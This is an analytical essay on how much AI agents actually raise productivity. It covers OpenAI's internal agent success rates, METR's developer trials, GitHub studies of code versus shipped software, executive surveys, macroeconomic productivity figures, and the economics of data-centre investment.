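|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run and serve models | 25% |

The second and fourth rates come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents did worst on some kinds of code, even though code is usually easier to check automatically than a written explanation. This may be because the code has to fit into large systems about which the agent has only partial information. Requests for it may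 also be longer.

OpenAI warned that a change in the mix of tasks could account for some of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If half of all requests are for monitoring and half are for serving code, the rates above give an overall success rate of 52%. If researchers learn what works and make monitoring three quarters of their requests, the rate rises to 65.5% even though the agents haven't improved. Researchers who trust a new model may also give it harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides real progress. Comparing only tasks of similar length removes part of this problem, but a two-hour monitoring job is still easier for an agent than two hours of serving code.

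OpenAI could separate the two effects by saving a sample of requests, with the files as they were at the time, and giving the same sample to each new model. This would provide a fixed test based on ordinary work and less tidy than a benchmark. Researchers would have to grade the results, though, and the sample would gradually stop resembling current work.

### Naam's estimates of 16 and 9 minutes

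The writer Ramez Naam thinks these records contradict the best-known forecasts of AI progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes, based on a chart that covers only one period, which Google released with Gemini 4 Argon. Extrapolating METR's time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his estimates.

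OpenAI's two published success rates allow a rough check. The calculation below uses the same kind of curve that METR fits to its tasks. It sets the task lengths for the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
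| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculated 80% horizon for October matches Naam's figure, though partly by chance, since he worked from OpenAI's charts and made an adjustment that this calculation leaves out. The calculation also supports his claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly, as it rose only about 30% in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's benchmark. Progress was therefore fast for users who can accept failure half the time, but slow for those who need success four times out of five.

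The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% figures, because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. Classifier errors or a different mix of tasks could easily cause a three-point change, so an exact growth rate for the 80% horizon is not very reliable.

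Naam adjusted OpenAI's rates upward because researchers sometimes make ambiguous or impossible requests and agents' tools sometimes break. Some correction is reasonable, since benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. In the rough calculation, assuming that 10% of requests were impossible raises the 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes, which closes only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

METR and OpenAI measure human time differently, which could explain much more of the gap. METR times skilled contractors who are new to a project, while OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would need for a colleague's request. If those estimates assume someone who already knows the code, the same task will look much shorter in OpenAI's record. Naam mentions estimates that an expert may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold, but the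 correct factor for OpenAI's tasks is unknown and probably varies by type of task.

A constant gap would delay the forecasts without refuting them. At one doubling every 4.2 months, agents would make up a 33-fold difference in about 21 months. Naam acknowledges that even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings, so his case depends on the gap growing. The 80% results support him, but the 50% results mostly don't. The records are good evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long agents can work reliably in a company, but they don't yet show that progress on real work is much slower than on benchmarks.

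### Why researchers use agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite these success rates. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. Infobae reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, and that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

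An agent that fails more than half the time can still save time if describing the task and checking the result are quick. Suppose a researcher spends 10 minutes describing a three-hour task and 30 minutes checking the result. At a 46% success rate, she avoids 83 minutes of work on average and spends 40, for a net saving of 43 minutes. If checking takes 90 minutes, she loses 17 minutes on average. Naam's 80% horizon measures how far someone can rely on an agent without much checking, so it can underestimate the agent's value to an expert who quickly recognises a bad result.

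Heavy use isn't proof of value, however, because researchers don't pay for the computing themselves and many of the tokens go to failed attempts. In a survey of 101 staff, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. On a separate question, the median answer was 40% of the team's staff. These sacrifices are large but hypothetical, so giving a few teams a real choice between agents and a larger computing budget would provide better evidence.

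Some signs of finished work don't depend on surveys. OpenAI reports that requests for help fell in one of its main technical support channels. Attendance also fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. This suggests that agents solve many routine problems that colleagues used to help with. The Indian Express reports that a team of Argon agents at Google found and applied changes that freed over 300 tebibytes of memory in the company's data centres. Google chose this example for a product launch, so it shows that agents can achieve such results but not how often they do.

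Agents contribute much less to choosing research directions. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had supplied all the central ideas they could name for GPT-6 Astra, and that models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea had worked well only after the agent suggested a change, Infobae reports. Post-training and safety researchers still attributed every idea to people. The researchers were judging their own originality, but they also had an interest in showing that their models were useful.

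### Experiments with software developers

None of these records shows how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 to find out. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

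The trial's speed results are now mainly of historical interest. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, and their familiarity with the code left less room for AI to help. The gap between how fast they thought they worked and their measured speed may have lasted longer, because it came from how they judged their own work. They may have noticed that AI saved them effort and assumed it also saved them time.

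METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more developers, and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

Selection effects probably made these estimates too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks but doesn't affect the rest, and she submits only the rest, even a perfectly randomised experiment will find no effect. METR also had trouble recording how long tasks took when developers ran several agents at once while doing something else. It thought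 AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered its data only weak evidence of how much.

METR's experience shows how hard it has become to run experiments that require some participants to work without AI. Fewer people would refuse to use an older model for a while, but comparing it with a newer one would measure only the gain from one generation to the next.

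He and colleagues measured how many changes developers make instead of how long each task takes. In July 2026 they reported that 802 developers were submitting pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, at 2.09 times their baseline rate. Their study has a much larger sample than METR's and counts work that developers actually submitted.

Developers can submit twice as many pull requests without producing twice as much useful software. They may split the same work into smaller changes, fix minor faults they would once have ignored, or submit code that needs more correction later. Colleagues also have to review the extra changes, so one developer's higher output can mean more work for others. The results from He and METR are compatible, because a developer with several agents can submit twice as many changes in a week even if each one takes almost as long to finish as it did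 before.

### Where AI stops closing gaps in expertise

AI might also let people do jobs outside their own field. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes an experiment at IG, a British financial technology company. Three groups of employees planned and then wrote an article for the company's website, some with IG's AI tools and some without. The first group were web analysts, who wrote such articles regularly, the second were marketing specialists, who did related work, and the third were data scientists and software developers, who had no experience of this kind of writing.

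Without AI, the web analysts planned much better articles than the marketing and technology specialists, but with it the three groups' plans were statistically indistinguishable. Marketing specialists with AI also wrote articles about as good as the analysts', while the technology specialists' articles were still worse with the same tools.

Interviews suggested that the technology specialists' own edits caused much of the difference. They couldn't judge the material the AI had supplied, and they made some of it worse. Because they valued short, direct text, they cut passages meant to attract readers, made articles too short for search engines and removed invitations to contact the company or sign up. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing.

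Merali found something similar with consultants and analysts, who submitted worse work than the best models' unaided answers. In both experiments, people sometimes made the result worse. A company could therefore get better articles from non-specialists by asking them to change less of the AI's text, but they would also miss more of its real mistakes. A fairer test of the "wall" would include a group that submitted the AI's text unedited. If those articles matched the specialists', the experiment would show a limit in how people edit rather than in what AI can write.

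The experiment covers one company and one kind of article, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as models improve. The result still fits the formula from GDPval. An expert can review a draft quickly and knows when to reject it. A novice takes longer and may wrongly accept or reject it, so the people with the most to gain from AI's knowledge are often the least able to check it.

### Why people and measurements disagree

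The clearest improvements are in work that someone can describe fully and check easily, such as drafting a professional document, answering a technical question or monitoring a training run. Models are also getting better at longer coding tasks, but they still fail a large share of them. Evidence of improvement is much weaker for work that requires choosing a goal, and the best evidence on design projects is more than a year old. Task length matters less than these differences suggest, since agents at OpenAI did far better at monitoring a training run than at launching one.

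People can overestimate how much AI helps when they compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken by hand. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to make a chart in ten minutes, and making it by hand would have taken five hours. This seems like a 30-fold gain, but if she would never have spent five hours on the chart, the benefit is only what the chart is worth to her, which might be half an hour of her time. As such tasks add up, the number of charts, experiments or pull requests rises much faster than the value of the work.

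Delays elsewhere in a project also reduce the gain. TechRadar reports that agents cut some work on experimental tools at OpenAI from several days to one, but that tasks that look finished can need substantial correction. If a project takes ten days and coding takes four of them, cutting coding to one day shortens the project by 30%, and two days of extra checking would reduce that to 10%. The developer remembers the three days saved on coding, but a colleague may do the extra checking.

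Measurements can also understate AI's benefit. METR's second experiment excluded many of the tasks on which developers most wanted AI, and timing each task separately misses the benefit of running several at once. Counting the projects a whole team gets accepted over several months, along with the hours spent on review and repair, would capture both that benefit and the time needed to correct mistakes.

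## Whether finished work raises the output of firms and economies

Software is the easiest place to trace a productivity gain from a single task to a product that customers use, because developers leave a record at every stage. They write lines of code in files, save related changes as a commit, ask colleagues to review the commits in a pull request, merge them into a project and eventually publish a release.

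### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been misleading because many developers who seem not to use AI use it privately.

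The table shows how much each kind of tool raised output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, a supervised agent writes and edits code while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent works alone on an assigned task. The last column is the sum of the three gains.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agent | Autonomous agent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
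| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none possible | 1.3 times |

The widely quoted 180% increase is in commits. Developers with all three kinds of tool wrote 17 times as much code but published only 30% more releases.

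Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two non-AI tools. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by about 23%, compared with 109% for supervised agents. Better models also seem to have increased the gain. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the effect rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

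The number of releases is a crude measure of output, though. If a team publishes an update every month, AI could double the number of improvements in each update without changing the number of releases. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry.

### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a bottleneck. Every stage combines the output of the stage before with more work, such as reviewing the code, testing it or deciding what to include. If AI speeds up only the writing, that other work holds back the result. They describe each stage with a formula, whose constants they chose to fit the autocomplete data:

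growth at this stage = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A is the previous stage's output as a multiple of its former level. With these weights, a 1% rise in the previous stage's output at first raises this stage's output by 0.75%, and a 1% rise in human effort raises it by 0.25%. The exponent comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The elasticity here is 0.25, which is close enough to zero that extra code is a poor replacement for human review.

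Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applied stage by stage, the formula gives 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases, which is close to what the developers produced. Even if A is infinite at the first stage, the formula gives only 9.5% more releases. Improving a tool that only writes code would therefore add almost no further releases, however good the tool became.

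Agents raised releases by more than this because they also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the review. The formula also assumes that people keep dividing their time as before, but a company can move developers from writing code to reviewing it. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends smaller teams and more staff for merging, releasing and maintaining software.

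### More apps but no more use

More releases are valuable only if people use them. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and a long decline in new apps on Google's Play Store ended. But use of each month's new releases in their first three months did not rise on any of the three stores. Demirer and colleagues measured use by downloads on the two Google stores and by the number of ratings on Apple's.

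They also found that a smaller share of new apps find even a small audience. On Apple's store, the share with at least ten ratings after three months fell by a third, from about 21% to 14%. But the number of new apps at least doubled, so the number that reached ten ratings probably rose by about a third. Their conclusion that the extra apps didn't give people products better suited to their tastes is therefore too strong. Flat total use is stronger evidence that the extra apps added little, but it doesn't show that the new apps are worse, because people have limited time for apps and may not find good new ones quickly.

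*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, gives a much smaller figure for programming as a whole. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by American developers but raised their quarterly output of code by only 3.6%. The 3.6% is an average that includes developers who used AI little or not at all, and it mostly reflects tools from before the latest agents. Still, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much more people produce.

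### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks in the first three countries and an Australian university asked identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. About 69% of firms used AI. In the paper's first version, from February, over 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. In the March revision, 89% reported no effect on labour productivity and more than 90% reported none on employment, according to People Matters.

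These answers are good evidence against large gains at most firms by the end of 2025, but weak evidence against small ones. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. At a company with 1,000 employees, that equals the work of about 14 people, and ordinary changes in sales could easily hide it. The question also covered the previous three years, and firms had no capable agents for most of that time.

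The executives' forecasts are consistent, since 0.8% more output with 0.7% fewer employees gives about 1.5% more output per person. But they may know little about AI, because they used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average and a quarter didn't use it at all. Employees in the survey, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and got a more positive answer. An earlier version of their paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, reports gains in labour productivity that were largest in finance and highly skilled services. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because large gains at a minority of firms can produce a positive average even if most firms see no gains. Baslandze and colleagues also found a gap they call a productivity paradox, which they think probably exists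 because revenue takes time to arrive.

Their measure of productivity relies on revenue, which can rise at one firm without the economy producing more. A bank that uses AI to attract customers from a rival earns more per employee, but the rival earns less, and the two together may produce no more than before. The gains came mostly from new products or higher demand, so they can be real for a firm and still overstate the gain to the economy.

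*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were extending agents across parts of their business, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who saw any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. That is higher than the 11% of firms that reported a productivity effect to Yotzov and colleagues, but McKinsey counted any contribution to profit, however small. The unchanged share suggests that companies expanded their use of agents before the agents earned much, though it doesn't show whether companies that already gained from AI gained more.

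### The largest technology companies and the rest

Fortune reports that 374 companies in the S&P 500 have mentioned AI on earnings calls. Early in 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in profit margins or analysts' earnings forecasts for S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology companies.

Slok compares companies that sell AI with those that mostly buy it. When an insurer pays Microsoft for AI tools, Microsoft's profit rises at once, while the insurer's rises only if the tools save more than they cost. High profits among sellers are therefore poor evidence that buyers have become more productive.

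Profit margins can also fail to reflect a real gain. If every insurer halves the cost of processing a claim, competition may force them to lower their prices by the amount saved. Customers would benefit, but the insurers' margins would stay the same. Slok's result is therefore more useful for judging whether shareholders have gained than whether AI has saved work. Comparing the hours companies need to process a claim before and after they adopt AI would be a better measure of work saved.

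### The claim that 95% of projects earned nothing

The best-known figure on failed projects comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project. They reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 managers at industry conferences. They reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many news outlets restated this as 95% of pilot projects failing.

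The report's figures concern specialised tools, built or bought for a particular business process. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use with a lasting effect. About a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, so the figures don't show that 95% of pilots failed. The 95% includes the 40% of organisations that never evaluated a specialised tool.

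General chatbots did better, and about 40% of organisations put them into use. Challapally and colleagues also found that employees at over 90% of companies used personal AI accounts for work, often without the company's knowledge. Any time they saved would not appear in the results of official projects.

Even the 5% is very uncertain. People at conferences aren't a random sample of managers, and the report measured success by what users or executives said about a tool, without checking company accounts. If three of 52 randomly chosen organisations had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 16%. The report is fair evidence that specialised tools often failed to get past a trial in early 2025, but it can't support a precise failure rate, and it predates most of the agents companies now use.

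### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau's regular survey gives a much lower adoption rate than the 69% that Yotzov and colleagues found. It counts a tiny shop and a large manufacturer equally, and most American firms are very small. It also covers only AI use in the previous two weeks.

The Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI in late 2025, which makes the long-run trend in adoption hard to read. It had asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, such as writing advertisements, the rate jumped to about 18%. A chart that joins the two series shows adoption nearly doubling within weeks, although firms had hardly changed what they did. On the new question alone, the rate rose steadily from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank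 of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026.

Surveys of workers show wider use, but it is often occasional. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2025 that 45% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, while only 10% used it daily. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts toward the 45% but will hardly affect a company's output.

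### Acemoglu's estimate, one input at a time

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of 0.66% shows how a small number of profitable uses leads to a small national gain. It relies on a standard result in economics, Hulten's theorem. For small changes, the gain in total factor productivity equals the affected tasks' share of the economy times the average saving in their cost:

productivity gain = share of tasks × cost saving

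0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu calculated the 4.6% by multiplying the share of tasks he estimates are open to AI (20%) by the share of those worth automating (23%). He calculated the 14.4% by multiplying an estimated 27% saving in labour costs by labour's share of a task's total cost, which is a little over half. He took the 27% from two early experiments with chatbots, one on writing and one on customer support.

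Rapid progress could change each of these inputs. More capable models would be able to do more tasks, cheaper and more reliable ones would make more of those tasks profitable, and agents that finish work alone would save more labour. The table uses invented values to show how much each change matters.

| Change | Share of tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's values | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
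| 40% of tasks open to AI instead of 20% | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| 50% of those profitable instead of 23% | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Labour saving of 50% instead of 27% | 4.6% | 26.7% | 1.2% |
| All three changes | 20% | 26.7% | 5.3% |

Each change alone roughly doubles the estimate, and all three together raise it eightfold. So moderate differences on several inputs can account for much of the disagreement among forecasters. Better models alone won't raise output much if few uses are profitable. Even if AI did 4.6% of the economy's work at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6%.

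The formula is less reliable for larger changes. If people can't easily replace other work with the tasks that AI has made cheaper, as Demirer and colleagues found for code, each further saving on those tasks adds less to output. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could make the gain much larger. The strongest reason to revise Acemoglu's number is that the two experiments he used predate useful agents, but nobody has yet measured how much agents cut costs across the economy.

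Higher estimates assume that AI will affect more work or produce larger savings on that work. ITPro reports that Yotzov and colleagues mention an estimate of 1.5 percentage points over ten years. Briggs's figure, which includes gains from new jobs, was 9.2%. The comparison below spreads each forecast evenly over the years it covers.

| Forecast | Total gain | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
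| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 10 years | 0.07 points |
| Estimate mentioned by Yotzov and colleagues | 1.5 points | 10 years | 0.15 points |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | 1.4% | 3 years | 0.5 points |
| Briggs | 9.2% | 10 years | 0.9 points |

The executives forecast labour productivity, which can also rise because workers have more equipment, so their forecast isn't fully comparable with Acemoglu's. But if they are right, AI will have a larger effect in three years than he expected in ten.

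### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics might also miss gains that are on their way, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology has to retrain staff, reorganise work and rewrite its procedures. These are investments, since they cost money now and bring benefits later, but national accounts mostly don't count them as output.

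Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to reorganising its work around AI. Recorded output falls to 90, so productivity appears to fall by 10%. If the reorganisation is worth 10 units, true productivity hasn't changed. Later, all 100 employees return to production and the new procedures let them make 105 units. Recorded productivity then rises by about 17% from its low point, to 5% above where it started, although part of that rise is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. Plotted over time, recorded productivity is shaped roughly like a letter J.

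Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure if the hidden investment that went with computers and software had been counted.

But a disappointing figure can always be explained as the bottom of the J-curve, and the same figure would appear if the technology were not very useful. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need evidence that firms are making the hidden investment. Baslandze and colleagues found that adoption at most firms was shallow and consisted mainly of subscriptions, with little investment in new equipment. A firm that has only bought chatbot accounts has probably not reorganised much, so the J-curve would predict neither a deep dip nor a large later gain. The J-curve explanation is more convincing for the minority of firms that are rebuilding their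 work around agents.

### American productivity through the third quarter of 2026

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade. Some economists think a similar pickup has now begun with AI.

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours worked at 0.1%. Productivity growth over the whole year was a more ordinary 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

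| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

US productivity has clearly grown faster than it did before the pandemic. But it grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, and no faster in the latest year, while use of AI kept rising. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* and include the revisions of November 2026. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* dates the stronger growth from late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and could not have affected national output.

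The dispute over US productivity growth in 2025 began in February 2026, when Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that it had been about 2.7%, and that the country was starting to see the gains the J-curve predicts. The first official average for the year, in CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, was 2.2%. Much of the gap comes from the choice of dates. An annual average compares all of 2025 with all of 2024. Comparing only the last quarters of the two years gave a higher figure, 2.8% (BLS, 2026), because productivity grew quickly in the middle of 2025.

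Brynjolfsson also relied on a forecast that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. The latest estimate is 0.2% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). A government shutdown, which doesn't count in business productivity, caused part of that weakness, but the lower estimate still removes some of the support for Brynjolfsson's figure. Batten reports a similar number, 2.7%, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, but his is the average annual growth since the start of 2023, as he calculated it after the third quarter of 2025.

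Even undisputed productivity growth of 2.7% wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Productivity can also rise because firms buy ordinary machinery, workers move to better jobs or weak firms close. Revisions can change measured growth too. BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, which raised measured productivity without any change in output. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.4%, which BLS later raised to 2.1%.

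That revision of 0.7 points is ten times the yearly gain that Acemoglu expected from AI, so national figures can't test his forecast for many years, if ever. They could show an effect as large as Briggs forecast sooner, but to attribute it to AI, economists would still need to find faster growth in the industries that use AI most. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3% in the latest quarter, so most of the growth came from other sectors. This fits the gains executives reported in finance and skilled services, but also many explanations unrelated to AI.

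### How data centres can raise GDP without raising productivity

Brown reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, a year of record spending on data centres. The construction itself adds to GDP.

Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so building a data centre can raise GDP without raising productivity. Suppose an economy produces $10 billion in 100 million hours, or $100 an hour, and the construction adds $100 million of output and a million hours of work. GDP rises by 1%, but output per hour is still $100. Productivity would rise only if the builders produced more per hour than the average worker, or if the data centre later helped other people produce more.

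Buying imported equipment does not directly raise GDP. If an American company buys $1 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports. Technology companies' total spending therefore overstates their direct contribution to American growth.

Once a data centre opens, it can earn a lot of revenue with very few employees, which raises labour productivity. Total factor productivity, which also accounts for the buildings and chips, would rise only if the company running it got more out of its labour and capital combined. An economy can therefore have higher GDP during construction and higher labour productivity afterwards without any gain in total factor productivity.

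### How quickly use can spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability can rise fast while its economic effects take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. Better models speed up the first step, but the later ones depend on training, regulation, legal responsibility and managers' willingness to reorganise.

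The main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. A company that adds an AI agent to an unchanged approval process may also gain little.

People have taken up generative AI much faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults had used it within two years of the release of its first popular product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. Firms don't need to rebuild a factory to use it, and most employees already have the computer they need. Agents may also help firms reorganise, for example by rewriting old software that would otherwise delay a change.

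Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these figures measure how many people use AI but not how much they use it. In the same 2024 survey, generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. A personal computer also cost far more than a free chatbot account, so people who bought computers probably intended to use them often. Their point still applied in early 2026, when the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for 1.5 hours a week, which would be less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

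A delay of decades seems most plausible in fields such as medicine, where a mistake can kill someone and regulators require long trials. In software, developers can adopt a new agent the day it appears, and few rules prevent them from releasing what it writes. Yet developers who had adopted every kind of tool still released only 30% more, because people had to review, test and finish the work, so slow adoption is not the only obstacle. Better models could remove some of the delay from these steps within a few years, since AI can learn to review code.

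## Whether the investment can keep growing

AI capability has risen while computing power and research budgets have grown several-fold a year. If progress depends on that growth, it will slow when spending grows more slowly, even if spending doesn't fall and researchers have hit no technical limit. Capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta is rising by about 78% in 2026. At that rate it would reach $7.3 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the American economy produces today, so its growth has to slow within a few years unless revenue grows on a similar scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies may cut their investment sharply if revenue disappoints, and further gains would then depend more on better algorithms.

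### What the equipment has to earn

A repayment calculation gives a rough idea of how much revenue would justify the spending. Treat the $730 billion that the four companies plan to invest in 2026 as a loan, which they repay in equal yearly amounts over the life of the equipment:

yearly payment = investment × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here r is the return investors want and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. With a 10% return and a five-year life, the payment is 26.4% of the investment, or about $193 billion a year. The companies also have to pay for electricity, staff and maintenance. If these take half of the revenue, the companies need about $385 billion a year to cover the equipment payment as well.

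| Assumed life of the equipment | Yearly payment | Revenue needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $294 billion | $587 billion |
| Five years | $193 billion | $385 billion |
| Servers (65%) six years, buildings (35%) 20 years | $139 billion | $278 billion |

The last row uses Alphabet's recent split between servers and data centres. The assumed life matters so much because a chip can lose most of its value while it still works. Customers will pay less to rent old chips once newer ones can do the same computation with less electricity.

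These amounts cover only one year's purchases. If the four companies kept spending $730 billion a year on equipment that lasts five years, they would eventually have five years' worth of equipment in use and would need about $1.9 trillion of revenue a year to pay for it. Some of that revenue would come from advertising, retail and ordinary cloud services, which use part of the equipment.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made a simpler calculation in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He started from a forecast that Nvidia would soon be selling $150 billion of data centre chips a year. He doubled this because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. Applied to spending of $730 billion a year, his method gives about $1.5 trillion, which is lower than $1.9 trillion because it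 doesn't include the 10% return for investors.

JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that the industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn 10% on the AI investment the bank expected through 2030. That is about $35 a month from every iPhone user. The $650 billion figure is so far below $1.9 trillion partly because annual payments can be smaller when they continue indefinitely than when they must recover the cost in five years.

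### What developers and cloud providers earn

The most reliable figures on a developer's revenue come from Anthropic, which published its share prospectus in October 2026. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* and later reports.

| Anthropic, $ billion | Revenue | Operating loss | Computing and infrastructure |
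|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 2.98 | about 2.4 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 8.06 | 7.33 |
| January–June 2026 | 16.29 | 0.69 | 8.95 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | about 0.6 | nearly 10 |

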